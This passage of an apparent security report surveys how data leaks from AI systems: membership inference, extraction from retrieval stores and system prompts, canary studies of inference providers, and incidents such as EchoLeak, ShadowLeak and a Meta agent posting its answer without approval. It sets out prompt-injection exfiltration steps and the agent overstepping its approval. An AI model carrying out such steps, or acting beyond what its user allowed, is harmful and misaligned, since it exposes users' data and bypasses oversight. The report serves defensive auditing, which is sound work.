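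Models reproduce less training data in ordinary use than under attack. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared the output of three open models with all their training data. When the prompt was an everyday sentence, at most 3 in 10,000 answers were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when the models were attacked with the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often reproduced as much training text as under attack, but most of it was licences, code and templates. Auditors therefore need to check what kind of text a model reproduces as well as how much.

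### Whether a record was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive even if the attacker already has the text. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on letters about patients with one disease, proof that a letter about someone was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

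Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than other text. The difficulty is knowing how well the model would have predicted the record without training on it. LiRA, one of the strongest attacks, estimates this by training many reference models, some with the record and some without. It then asks which group the target model resembles:

score = P(target's result | record in training data) / P(target's result | record not in training data)

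Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a record from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test LiRA on a larger scale than before. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Repeating data made the attack more successful. The AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when a small model trained on half the data twice instead of all of it once.

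An attack can perform reasonably well on average and still be unreliable on individual records. Hayes and colleagues trained one model 127 times on the same data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. The attack's AUC stayed close to 0.75 across these runs. But when the attack was set to wrongly flag 2% of outside records as training data, its results for about 18% of the training records were indistinguishable from coin flips.

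Earlier papers had reported much better results from attacks that needed less computation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that many of these papers used flawed test data. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles written since the start of 2023 as outside data. A simple program with no access to the model identified 94.7% of the older articles from their words alone, while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. So an attack could do well on this test by recognising an article's age.

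Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing models part-way through training. The developers had shuffled the data beforehand, so the text a model had already processed was of the same kind as the text still to come. On one family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, no better than guessing. They left out LiRA because it needed too much computation, so this result doesn't contradict the modest success Hayes and colleagues had with it.

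*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) argues that even LiRA's success has been overstated, partly because tests usually take half their records from the training data. Suppose an attack correctly flags 20% of training records and wrongly flags 1% of others. If half the records tested are from the training data, about 95% of the flagged records will be too. If only one in 100 is, about 17% of the flagged records will be. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk rather than to identify a few as proven members.

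These doubts mostly concern models trained in a single pass over enormous collections. Companies often fine-tune models with several passes over a small collection, which makes membership inference much easier, according to *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). An auditor should therefore not assume that a model fine-tuned on a few hundred contracts is safe because attacks on large models gave weak results. Tests of extraction and membership inference also can't replace each other, since Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how easily its membership could be inferred.

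### Documents in a retrieval store

An assistant is supposed to quote from its retrieval store, so data is easier to extract from the store than from the model's weights. The attacker has to ask questions that make the search return useful passages, then get the model to copy them in full.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024), Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried to extract text from the stored files of 25 customised versions of ChatGPT. They succeeded with all 25 within two questions. With 100 questions, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a collection of about 1.6 million words (about 47,000 words). They recovered more words from the larger collection, so size alone doesn't protect a store's contents.

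*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses medical conversations, emails from the energy company Enron, *Harry Potter* and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. It varies whether the store holds them as whole documents, as passages, or as short statements linking two people or things. A store of such statements could reveal who did business with whom without containing any of the original sentences. A model may be able to recite well-known texts such as *Harry Potter* from its weights, so a tester has to check that the text came from the store.

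If a company's own assistant applies each employee's permissions when it searches, an employee who extracts documents this way gets only files they could have opened anyway. The attack matters more when the assistant uses a service account or answers questions from the public.

An attacker who steals only embeddings may still be able to recover the text they came from. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that guesses the text, compares the guess's embedding with the stolen one, and repeatedly corrects the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, as well as patients' names from clinical notes. Longer passages were much harder to recover exactly, and the attacker needs access to the model that produced the embeddings. Still, a company should protect an index of embeddings as carefully as the documents themselves.

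### Secrets in the context

Developers sometimes put passwords or access tokens in the system prompt and tell the model not to reveal them. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested nine set-ups of this kind with more than 20,000 attacks. Each system prompt contained three secrets. A second model wrote ten attacks per round and used the answers to improve the next round. Both the attacking model and the model under attack were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

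Attackers extracted the secrets almost immediately when there was no defence. The other set-ups looked reasonably safe after 25 rounds, but most failed when the attacks continued for up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's messages for attacks | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
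| Telling the model that the system prompt takes priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

The output filter is an ordinary program that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two set-ups that included it, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. They conclude that the filter was the only defence that did not fail.

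That conclusion is a little too strong, because combining the other defences limited the damage even though each one failed alone. With all of them in place and no filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but the highest score was 0.10. Each of the three secrets was worth 0.30, so none appeared in full.

The filter's perfect record is also due in large part to how the researchers scored it. Both the filter and the scoring program looked for exact text, so the scoring program would usually have missed any leak that the filter missed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model encoded, reworded or spelled out one character at a time. An attacker could also learn about a secret by asking a series of questions and noting which ones the model refuses to answer, without the secret ever appearing. A filter that checks only the answer to the user would not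 stop an agent from putting the secret in a web request.

This kind of filter works well for an access token, which is useless unless it is exact, but poorly for a contract. The assistant can give away a contract term without copying a phrase, for example by telling a competitor that Harlow pays a penalty of 2% a week for late delivery.

The researchers also attacked three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, or about 100 attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak, which contained all three secrets. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have lasted longer partly because its attacks were weaker. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Their simplest advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt and let a separate program use them,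 which doesn't require the company's products.

### Timing and encrypted traffic

Some leaks come from response times rather than the model's text. When a provider caches part of the context, a prompt that begins like a recent one gets a faster answer. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and measure the delay. A fast answer suggests that someone else recently sent the same text.

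In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether providers shared prompt caches between users, which could let an attacker infer from response times what someone else had sent. They sent the same prompts from separate accounts and compared the response times statistically. Seven providers, including OpenAI, were sharing caches. After the researchers warned them, several made changes, such as keeping each organisation's cache separate. The attack is hard to use against most documents because the attacker has to guess the beginning of the text correctly. It is better suited to confirming a suspicion, for example that a company is using a particular standard form.

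Encryption hides the words of a chatbot's answer but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. Chatbots usually send an answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so the packet sizes and timing form a pattern. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that uses this pattern to identify the topic of a conversation. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions, and the classifiers did so almost perfectly for many of the 28 models tested.

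An internet provider or someone on the same wireless network could collect such traffic without contacting the AI system. They would learn the topic but not the words, and would have to train a classifier for each topic in advance. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to the data they send, which disguises the size of each piece. Mistral and xAI also introduced protections. This padding doesn't hide who is using the service or when.

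### Effort and laboratory conditions

Attackers extracted the most data with the least effort from retrieval stores and system prompts. Two questions were enough to get text from a customised chatbot, and about 100 automated attacks extracted every secret from an undefended prompt. Extracting a book from Claude took hundreds of requests and a jailbreak, and LiRA needed 128 reference models for modest results. An auditor with limited time should usually start with the stores and prompts, unless the company has fine-tuned a model on its own records.

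Real attackers would generally find extracting data harder than researchers do. Researchers know what they are looking for and can check each result against the original, whereas a thief who gets a contract clause out of a model may not know whether it is genuine. Researchers can also send thousands of hostile prompts without losing their account, while a provider that monitors its logs might notice an attacker who sends a few dozen.

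Scoring by exact text, by contrast, can make a system look safer than it is. A competitor who wants to know what Harlow charges only needs the price, which the system can reveal without quoting the contract.

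## Measurements of AI services in use

Laboratory attacks show what someone could get out of an AI system, but not whether anyone is reading customers' data now. Providers rarely let outsiders search their servers for intruders, so researchers plant bait and wait for someone to take it, or look for servers and files that anyone on the internet can open.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

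From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, and colleagues sent nearly two million prompts to AI services to find out who would read them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that three providers were breached, prompts were stolen and zero data retention settings were ignored.

The prompts contained canaries, which are unique planted secrets whose later use proves that a person or program has seen the text containing them. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt had a one-time web address, a fake login and a working key to an empty account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Some canaries were links to private collections of code.

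Moore put each secret, such as a key or an address, in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report. Nobody could realistically guess these secrets, and no legitimate system had a reason to use them. If somebody signed in with a key, the researchers could look up which prompt it came from and where they had sent that prompt.

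A canary can show which prompt leaked but not who leaked it, because several companies may handle a request before it reaches the model. To narrow down the source, the researchers sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets people later used. If people used only the secrets sent through one reseller, the leak was probably on that reseller's route.

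The researchers also mapped the routes, using error messages and images. When a request fails, a service may copy the next service's error message into its own, so the nested messages can reveal a chain of companies. If a prompt includes the web address of an image, the service that downloads the image reveals its own internet address. Under30CEO reports that the researchers mapped about 2,000 routes, and that hundreds included a system they could not identify. A customer on one of those routes would struggle to list everyone who handles its prompts, let alone check how long each keeps the data.

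### Who read the prompts

At least three hosting providers, companies that run models on their own computers for others to use, showed signs of a break-in. In the worst breach, attackers stole about 200 of the AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours and ran tens of thousands of commands with them, searching the account for stored files and passwords and trying to switch on AI models at the account owner's expense. The earliest breach began in mid-July, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, and none of the three providers knew about its breach until Dragos contacted them.

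One provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. The attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, since those came in the same way. Even a thorough test of the model would not have detected the copying.

Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace for AI services could view and keep customers' prompts using ordinary logging. A penetration tester looking for a flaw to exploit might well have approved such a marketplace, since the logging worked as designed.

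The researchers also found that providers did not always honour privacy settings. Most of the detailed evidence is about MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer that Dragos did not name at first. Someone or something opened the planted web addresses from more than half of the requests sent to MiniMax's models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, so these settings evidently gave no protection.

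According to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, the visits typically came two or three days later from an internet connection in Singapore. They followed only requests sent to MiniMax's own cloud, not requests to its models when other companies ran them independently. This is good evidence that MiniMax's service, not its models, caused the visits.

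MiniMax said that its security system had collected links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had since deleted the stored links and had found no sign that conversations reached third parties. A scanner could explain the regular visits from Singapore. But Sentinel Assam's *Chinese AI Services Spark Security Concerns Over Confidential Data Access* reports that one link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it, and that three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. A scanner doesn't easily explain that, nor does it explain attempts to download the private code, although Moore could not tell who made them. MiniMax's public statement did not mention the workplace chat or the download attempts.

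Even if MiniMax's explanation is complete, the company stored parts of prompts whose senders had asked it to store nothing. A link can also be a secret, since many file-sharing services let anyone with the link open the file.

### How the companies responded

Several hosting providers published explanations, which ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and The Standard describe.

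| Provider | What it says happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Some requests to three models in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker broke into a server that was processing requests | Requests to one DeepSeek model on 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
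| Novita | A routing mistake sent requests to MiniMax's own service | Some requests to MiniMax models from 28 May to 11 November |
| Atlas Cloud | It forwarded requests to MiniMax, having chosen data centres in Singapore to keep the data out of China | Requests to three MiniMax models |

Only Phala describes an attack on the computers that ran the model. Together lost prompts that it had stored, so deleting them sooner would have reduced the damage. Moore writes that a privacy flag binds only the first company that receives a prompt. Novita and Atlas Cloud passed prompts to another company, and their own retention settings could not control what that company did with them.

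Many of the prompts travelled through OpenRouter, which routes requests to dozens of hosting providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the findings showed no breach of the company's own systems. OpenRouter removed three providers and notified all customers who might have lost data. It also withdrew the zero data retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary, so the total may include endpoints that did not retain data.

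ENTER.CO identifies the three removed providers as Together, Phala and Novita. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter lists these three only as providers that have published notices, and by 1 December it had still not named the ones it removed. OpenRouter is now adapting Moore's method to run regular canary tests, and is checking network paths for providers that forward requests to someone else. Endpoints that lost the label must pass validation to regain it.

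### What canaries miss

Use of a planted canary key is strong evidence of a leak. An unused key proves little, because a thief can read stolen prompts, sell them or train a model on them without using the key. Three is therefore the minimum number of breached providers, and the study doesn't show that the others were secure.

The kind of bait also determines who takes it. In 2024, the security company Permiso deliberately published an AWS key on GitHub. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that attackers tried the key within minutes, and about 40 days later ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days, mostly for a sexual role-play chatbot. Attackers like these want free computing. A competitor who wanted to know what Harlow charges would have no use for an AWS key, and using one would risk exposing the theft.

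Skilled thieves may recognise canaries as decoys. Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3, said in an interview that expert human attackers touched planted decoys 37% of the time and AI attackers 92% of the time. The interview, Kantrowitz's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, was a paid promotion for Horizon3, so the exact figures may be unreliable. If the difference is real, canaries will catch a larger share of thieves as more thieves use AI agents, and a rise in the number of stolen canaries won't necessarily mean theft has become more common.

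The study also can't provide a rate for AI services in general. Moore's team did not choose providers at random, and Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* notes that the results do not show that all providers leak. Repeated prompts to one provider mostly measure that provider, so even two million prompts don't make the sample representative. About 200 stolen keys in two million prompts is one in 10,000, but no customer faced that risk. The risk was much higher for customers of the breached provider in late October and much lower for customers of a secure provider.

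### Routers that change the answer

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, tested 428 routers with canaries and checked whether the routers tampered with models' answers. They bought access to 28 through online shops such as Taobao and found 400 free ones in public forums and similar communities. Coin Insider reports that nine routers inserted malicious code and 17 touched the researchers' AWS keys. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could have missed the attack.

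About 2% of the routers tampered with answers and 4% touched keys. Live Bitcoin News' *LLM Routers Are Stealing Crypto* says that 26 routers inserted code, but that figure probably adds the nine that tampered with answers to the 17 that touched keys. Free and cut-price routers are likely to be worse than the ones a large company would buy, so the percentages apply only to free and cut-price routers, though they do confirm that some routers tamper with answers.

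Developers sometimes connect to a server without knowing who runs it. Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a decoy model server on the internet. Scanners found it, and somebody gave it the names of popular models and added it to directories of free AI services. A developer's coding agent then connected and sent its conversation history, a list of files and a list of the tools it could run on the developer's machine. The researcher did nothing with this data, but a criminal could have replied with a command.

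### Leaked keys and open servers

Secrets also leak when developers publish them by mistake. In November 2025, the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub for keys belonging to the 50 companies on a *Forbes* list of leading AI firms. The search extended beyond the main code collections to deleted copies and employees' own projects. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that 65% of the companies had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify. One key gave access to about a thousand private models. Half of Wiz's warnings to the companies got no reply or never arrived.

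These are well-funded firms with many programmers, so the 65% figure doesn't apply to companies that only buy AI services. It is still a reason not to assume that a famous supplier keeps its keys safe. Size didn't reliably predict leaks either. One company with 14 listed members and no public code had leaked a secret, while another with 28 members and 60 public code repositories had not.

Users also publish secrets in chatbot conversations. Obsidian Security's *Incident Watch* describes a researcher who collected 143,000 conversations from publicly accessible links. The conversations included an access token in a valid format and some AWS access key IDs, which can't be used to access an account without the matching secret keys. Secrets in public conversations could also end up in a model's training data.

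In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys reported that an internet scan had found 175,000 computers in 130 countries running Ollama, a program for hosting models on one's own machine, that anyone could reach. They included home computers as well as cloud servers (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries*, 2026). The scan counts a hobbyist's empty machine the same as a law firm's, so it measures how many servers people leave open, not how much sensitive data is at risk. Still, it shows that strangers can reach a privately hosted model if its owner sets up the network badly.

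Attackers run such scans as well. GreyNoise, a company that monitors them, recorded more than 91,000 sessions of probing against AI servers, according to FIR Risk's *INTEL-3* (2026). This total doesn't necessarily mean there were many attackers. Plurilock, in what appears to be an account of the same data, attributes 80,469 sessions over 11 days to just two internet addresses. Those addresses sent harmless messages such as "hi", apparently to see which models would respond.

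### Field results and laboratory results

The attackers in these studies mostly wanted credentials, and they seldom had to manipulate a model to get them. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a decoy system that ran for 72 hours in May and received plenty of scanning and attempts to collect passwords, but few attacks specific to AI. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* explains that AI gateways attract attackers partly because a single gateway can hold a company's keys for every model provider it uses.

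By October, attackers had automated the search for model keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that Amazon's decoy servers caught AI agents stealing keys from exposed applications and using them to pay for more searching. The agents ran on Artex, a penetration-testing program. In November, Moore's team also saw Artex among the tools of the attackers who were using the team's stolen keys.

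Laboratory tests would have missed most of these problems. Researchers who try to extract data by questioning a model can't detect a reseller reading the logs, and a model with a perfect score on prompt injection tests may still run on a server that an attacker controls. Laboratory tests and measurements of services in use both support keeping passwords out of prompts, for instance with a filter that removes keys in known formats before a request leaves the company.

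Field studies that use decoy model servers attract people looking for keys or free computing, so they reveal little about how often someone sends a hostile email to an office assistant. None of these studies counts such emails, or hostile instructions on public web pages. A search of the web could count the pages, but it would also pick up jokes and security articles that quote attacks, and it wouldn't show how many agents had read the pages. To estimate how many attacks an assistant will face, researchers would need a decoy that reads mail and web pages as a real assistant does.

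## Security incidents and data exposures

Nobody has counted the hostile emails that reach AI office assistants, but investigators have reconstructed several incidents in enough detail to show which controls failed. Practitioners disagree about the main cause. The security firm SRLabs reports in *AI Security* that the easiest way into the AI deployments it has tested was an ordinary security flaw, such as a debugging page left switched on or an account with too many permissions. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that AI assistants have created a new kind of vulnerability, because an attacker can use a model's normal helpfulness to leak data. Six cases from 2025 and 2026 help test these views.

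### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They called the attack EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim published the details in June.

The email contained an indirect prompt injection, which did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search brought up the email. Copilot then took the most sensitive details from its context and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's computer loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker. The attacker needed no password, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past three safeguards that should have stopped it.

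| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looked for injected instructions in incoming text | The email read like an ordinary request to the employee |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| A rule that answers could load images only from approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the attacker's address |

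The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer gave no hint of where the instructions had come from.

Only the first failure is specific to AI. Web developers have long struggled with incomplete filters and with trusted servers that fetch any address they receive. If the Teams service had refused unknown addresses, Copilot would still have followed the instructions in the email, but the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link. Reddy and Gujral also expect that strict rules on what an answer can load would block the final step, though they worked from public accounts and didn't reproduce the attack.

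Microsoft rated the severity of the EchoLeak flaw at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how bad an attack could be. EchoLeak showed that a working product could leak data this way, but Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked through it.

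Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's research tool when it was connected to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email made the tool search the inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The tool sent the data from the provider's servers, so security software on the user's computer and network could have missed it.

### Access tokens stolen from the Drift chat agent

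Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It is owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many of the companies using Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift stored the access tokens for these connections.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud servers and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

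Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The intruder logged in on 12 August and spent several days learning how the company organised its records. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs, but only after Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it on 23 August.

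Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into requests for help. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 access tokens for its own services, but saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues believe the intruder mainly wanted such credentials, which could give access to other companies' systems.

The intruder didn't need to manipulate the chat agent's model for any of this. Stealing the same tokens from a calendar program would have worked just as well. Salesloft didn't explain in its account how the intruder first got into GitHub, but as part of its repairs it replaced secrets found in its code. The customers' systems also accepted the stolen tokens from unfamiliar internet addresses. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, so restricting the tokens to that list would probably have blocked the exports.

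### Open access to McKinsey's Lilli

Consultants at McKinsey use an internal assistant called Lilli to search the firm's research and discuss client work. On 28 February 2026, the security start-up CodeWall attacked Lilli from outside with an automated tool. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that Lilli had more than 200 access points for other software, 22 of which required no login.

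Of the 22, one saved users' searches in a database. Its programmers used parameterised queries for the search terms but inserted the names of the data fields directly into the database commands, which allowed SQL injection through the field names. CodeWall says McKinsey's scanners missed the flaw for more than two years. Most tools test the values that users enter and ignore the field names, according to Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*.

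CodeWall says that within two hours it could read and change the whole database, including 46.5 million chat messages, and that it could reach 728,000 files. In its *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), McKinsey says it fixed the flaw within hours and that an investigation, supported by outside specialists, found no evidence that CodeWall or any other outsider had accessed client data.

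Kiledjian points out that both accounts could be true, because CodeWall describes what it could have reached and McKinsey describes what someone actually opened. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples, and its totals may be counts of database rows. In the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk". If so, CodeWall would have had a list of file names, which can still be sensitive if they mention clients or deals.

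McKinsey's statement covers only client information, so it doesn't rule out CodeWall's claim that it saw data about employees. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended CodeWall's account before publication. If so, CodeWall probably didn't invent the flaw, but McKinsey may not have confirmed every number.

The method of entry was ordinary, but it created an unusual risk because Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them. Unlike copying documents, rewriting the prompts could change the advice that tens of thousands of consultants receive. CodeWall does not say it changed any prompts. It says such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but Kiledjian replies that this depends on how the company monitors its database.

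### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation. In its report, Binance traced the theft back to June, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026).

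| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team downloaded tampered software while trying to install an AI coding tool | Information about the engineer's role and colleagues, before Binance replaced the computer and credentials |
| September | Another engineer downloaded a test assignment from a fake recruiter | Control of that engineer's computer |
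| 20 October | The attackers used this computer and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of two wallet engineers | A permission to put new software on Binance's servers |
| 29 October | They used stolen credentials to install and run their own program | Access to the system that authorises transfers |

Fake recruiters, malware and stolen credentials are old methods. The press accounts don't explain how the attackers misused the AI tool, so it is unclear whether that step was new. The attackers may have manipulated the tool's model with injected text, or given it commands from the infected computer, as the employee could have done. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", which fits either explanation.

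If the attackers only gave commands, an ordinary remote-management program with the same permissions would have worked equally well for them. The failure would then be that a tool available to one engineer could take control of other engineers' machines. The attackers also needed stolen credentials to be enough for Binance's servers to accept new software. A check by a second person at that point might have stopped the theft even after the AI tool had failed.

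Binance had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by early November, according to The Block, and said it would cover customers' losses.

### Exposures without an outside attacker

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague posted on an internal forum. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, reported that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. As a result, for nearly two hours staff could open company and user data they weren't authorised to see, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026). ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as more than two hours.

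Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, the company had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Meta's spokesperson told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, and that the person who acted on the answer would have prevented the exposure by checking further.

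Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, argued in ITPro that the case is a fundamentally different kind of threat because the agent needed no special access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted it. But only the unapproved post was specific to agents. The second failure was that an employee could apparently open sensitive data to others without review. Employees also trust human colleagues, whose bad advice could have led to the same exposure.

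The other exposure would come from the sale of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Users' chats would go to the buyer along with the platform, which is lawful if a court approves it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December, it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, according to Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the court has scheduled its hearing for 7 and 8 December and that the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

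These chats are linked to profile names and internet addresses, and in some of them users describe self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. US states opposing the sale cite court documents that list more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to people under 18. IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* was published before the auction, and Character.AI has since said that the buyer won't receive any accounts of users under 18. If the company relies on the ages users gave at sign-up, this won't protect children who claimed to be adults.

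Character.AI says it isn't selling data to a data buyer, since Smirks and Pangs will keep the service running and users will keep their conversations. The states object that the contract does not require the buyer to follow the existing privacy policy or honor users' deletion requests. The buyer could therefore run the service as promised and still use the chats in ways users never agreed to.

Character.AI's privacy promises were unclear. Crowell & Moring's *Ambiguous Privacy Policy Compels Judge to Appoint Privacy Ombudsman in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the company's policy allowed it to disclose data when selling its assets, but the company stated in a notice on its website that it did not sell personal information for money. The judge ordered the appointment of an independent ombudsman to review the sale.

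Companies without chatbots have had the same problem. In 2025, the genetic testing company 23andMe and the authorities disagreed over who should protect its customers' data during its bankruptcy (Bauer, 2025, *23andMe Bankruptcy Update*). Character.AI's case is unusual because, according to Crowell & Moring, one of its own chatbots apparently said that whatever a user shared would stay between the two of them. The company's written policy did not guarantee this. Access controls can't prevent exposure to a buyer, who would have every right to open the database. The company could have prevented it only by keeping less data.

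### Ordinary weaknesses or a new way in

The three cases where an outsider got into a live system all began in ordinary ways, with access to a code account at Salesloft, an open access point at McKinsey, and malware at Binance. SRLabs, which sells security tests, describes a similar case from its own work. The developers of an enterprise assistant had left a debugging mode on, which led to administrators' credentials and then to the assistant's own access tokens. The testers did not need to attack the model. SRLabs presents this as a single case, not as evidence about such systems in general.

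*McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, by D'Angelo, also classifies the incident as an ordinary security failure. D'Angelo's company, Promptfoo, sells tools for testing AI models, so it had more to gain from presenting the incident as an attack on a model.

Flaws presented as AI problems can be ordinary software flaws. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations from July 2026 as signs of a single underlying problem with agents. In one of them, a malicious browser extension could get Anthropic's Claude for Chrome to read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar by imitating the user's click, because Claude's extension didn't check whether the click was real. This is a conventional programming mistake, but the assistant's access to so many accounts made it much more serious.

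Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* similarly says that a familiar misconfiguration led to a worse exposure because the company had logged every interaction. A break-in at McKinsey could expose 46.5 million messages only because the firm's AI platform, Lilli, had stored them.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. SRLabs focuses on how attackers get in, and the cases support its view that ordinary weaknesses usually come first. Reddy and Gujral examine what a model makes possible. EchoLeak supports them because the attack needed no open access point or excessive permission, and Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read. A company could fix every fault SRLabs looks for and still be vulnerable to an email like the one used in EchoLeak.

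Testing access points and permissions first is therefore sensible, because they take less work to check and attackers are known to exploit them. But passing these tests is little evidence of whether an outsider's text can steer the assistant.
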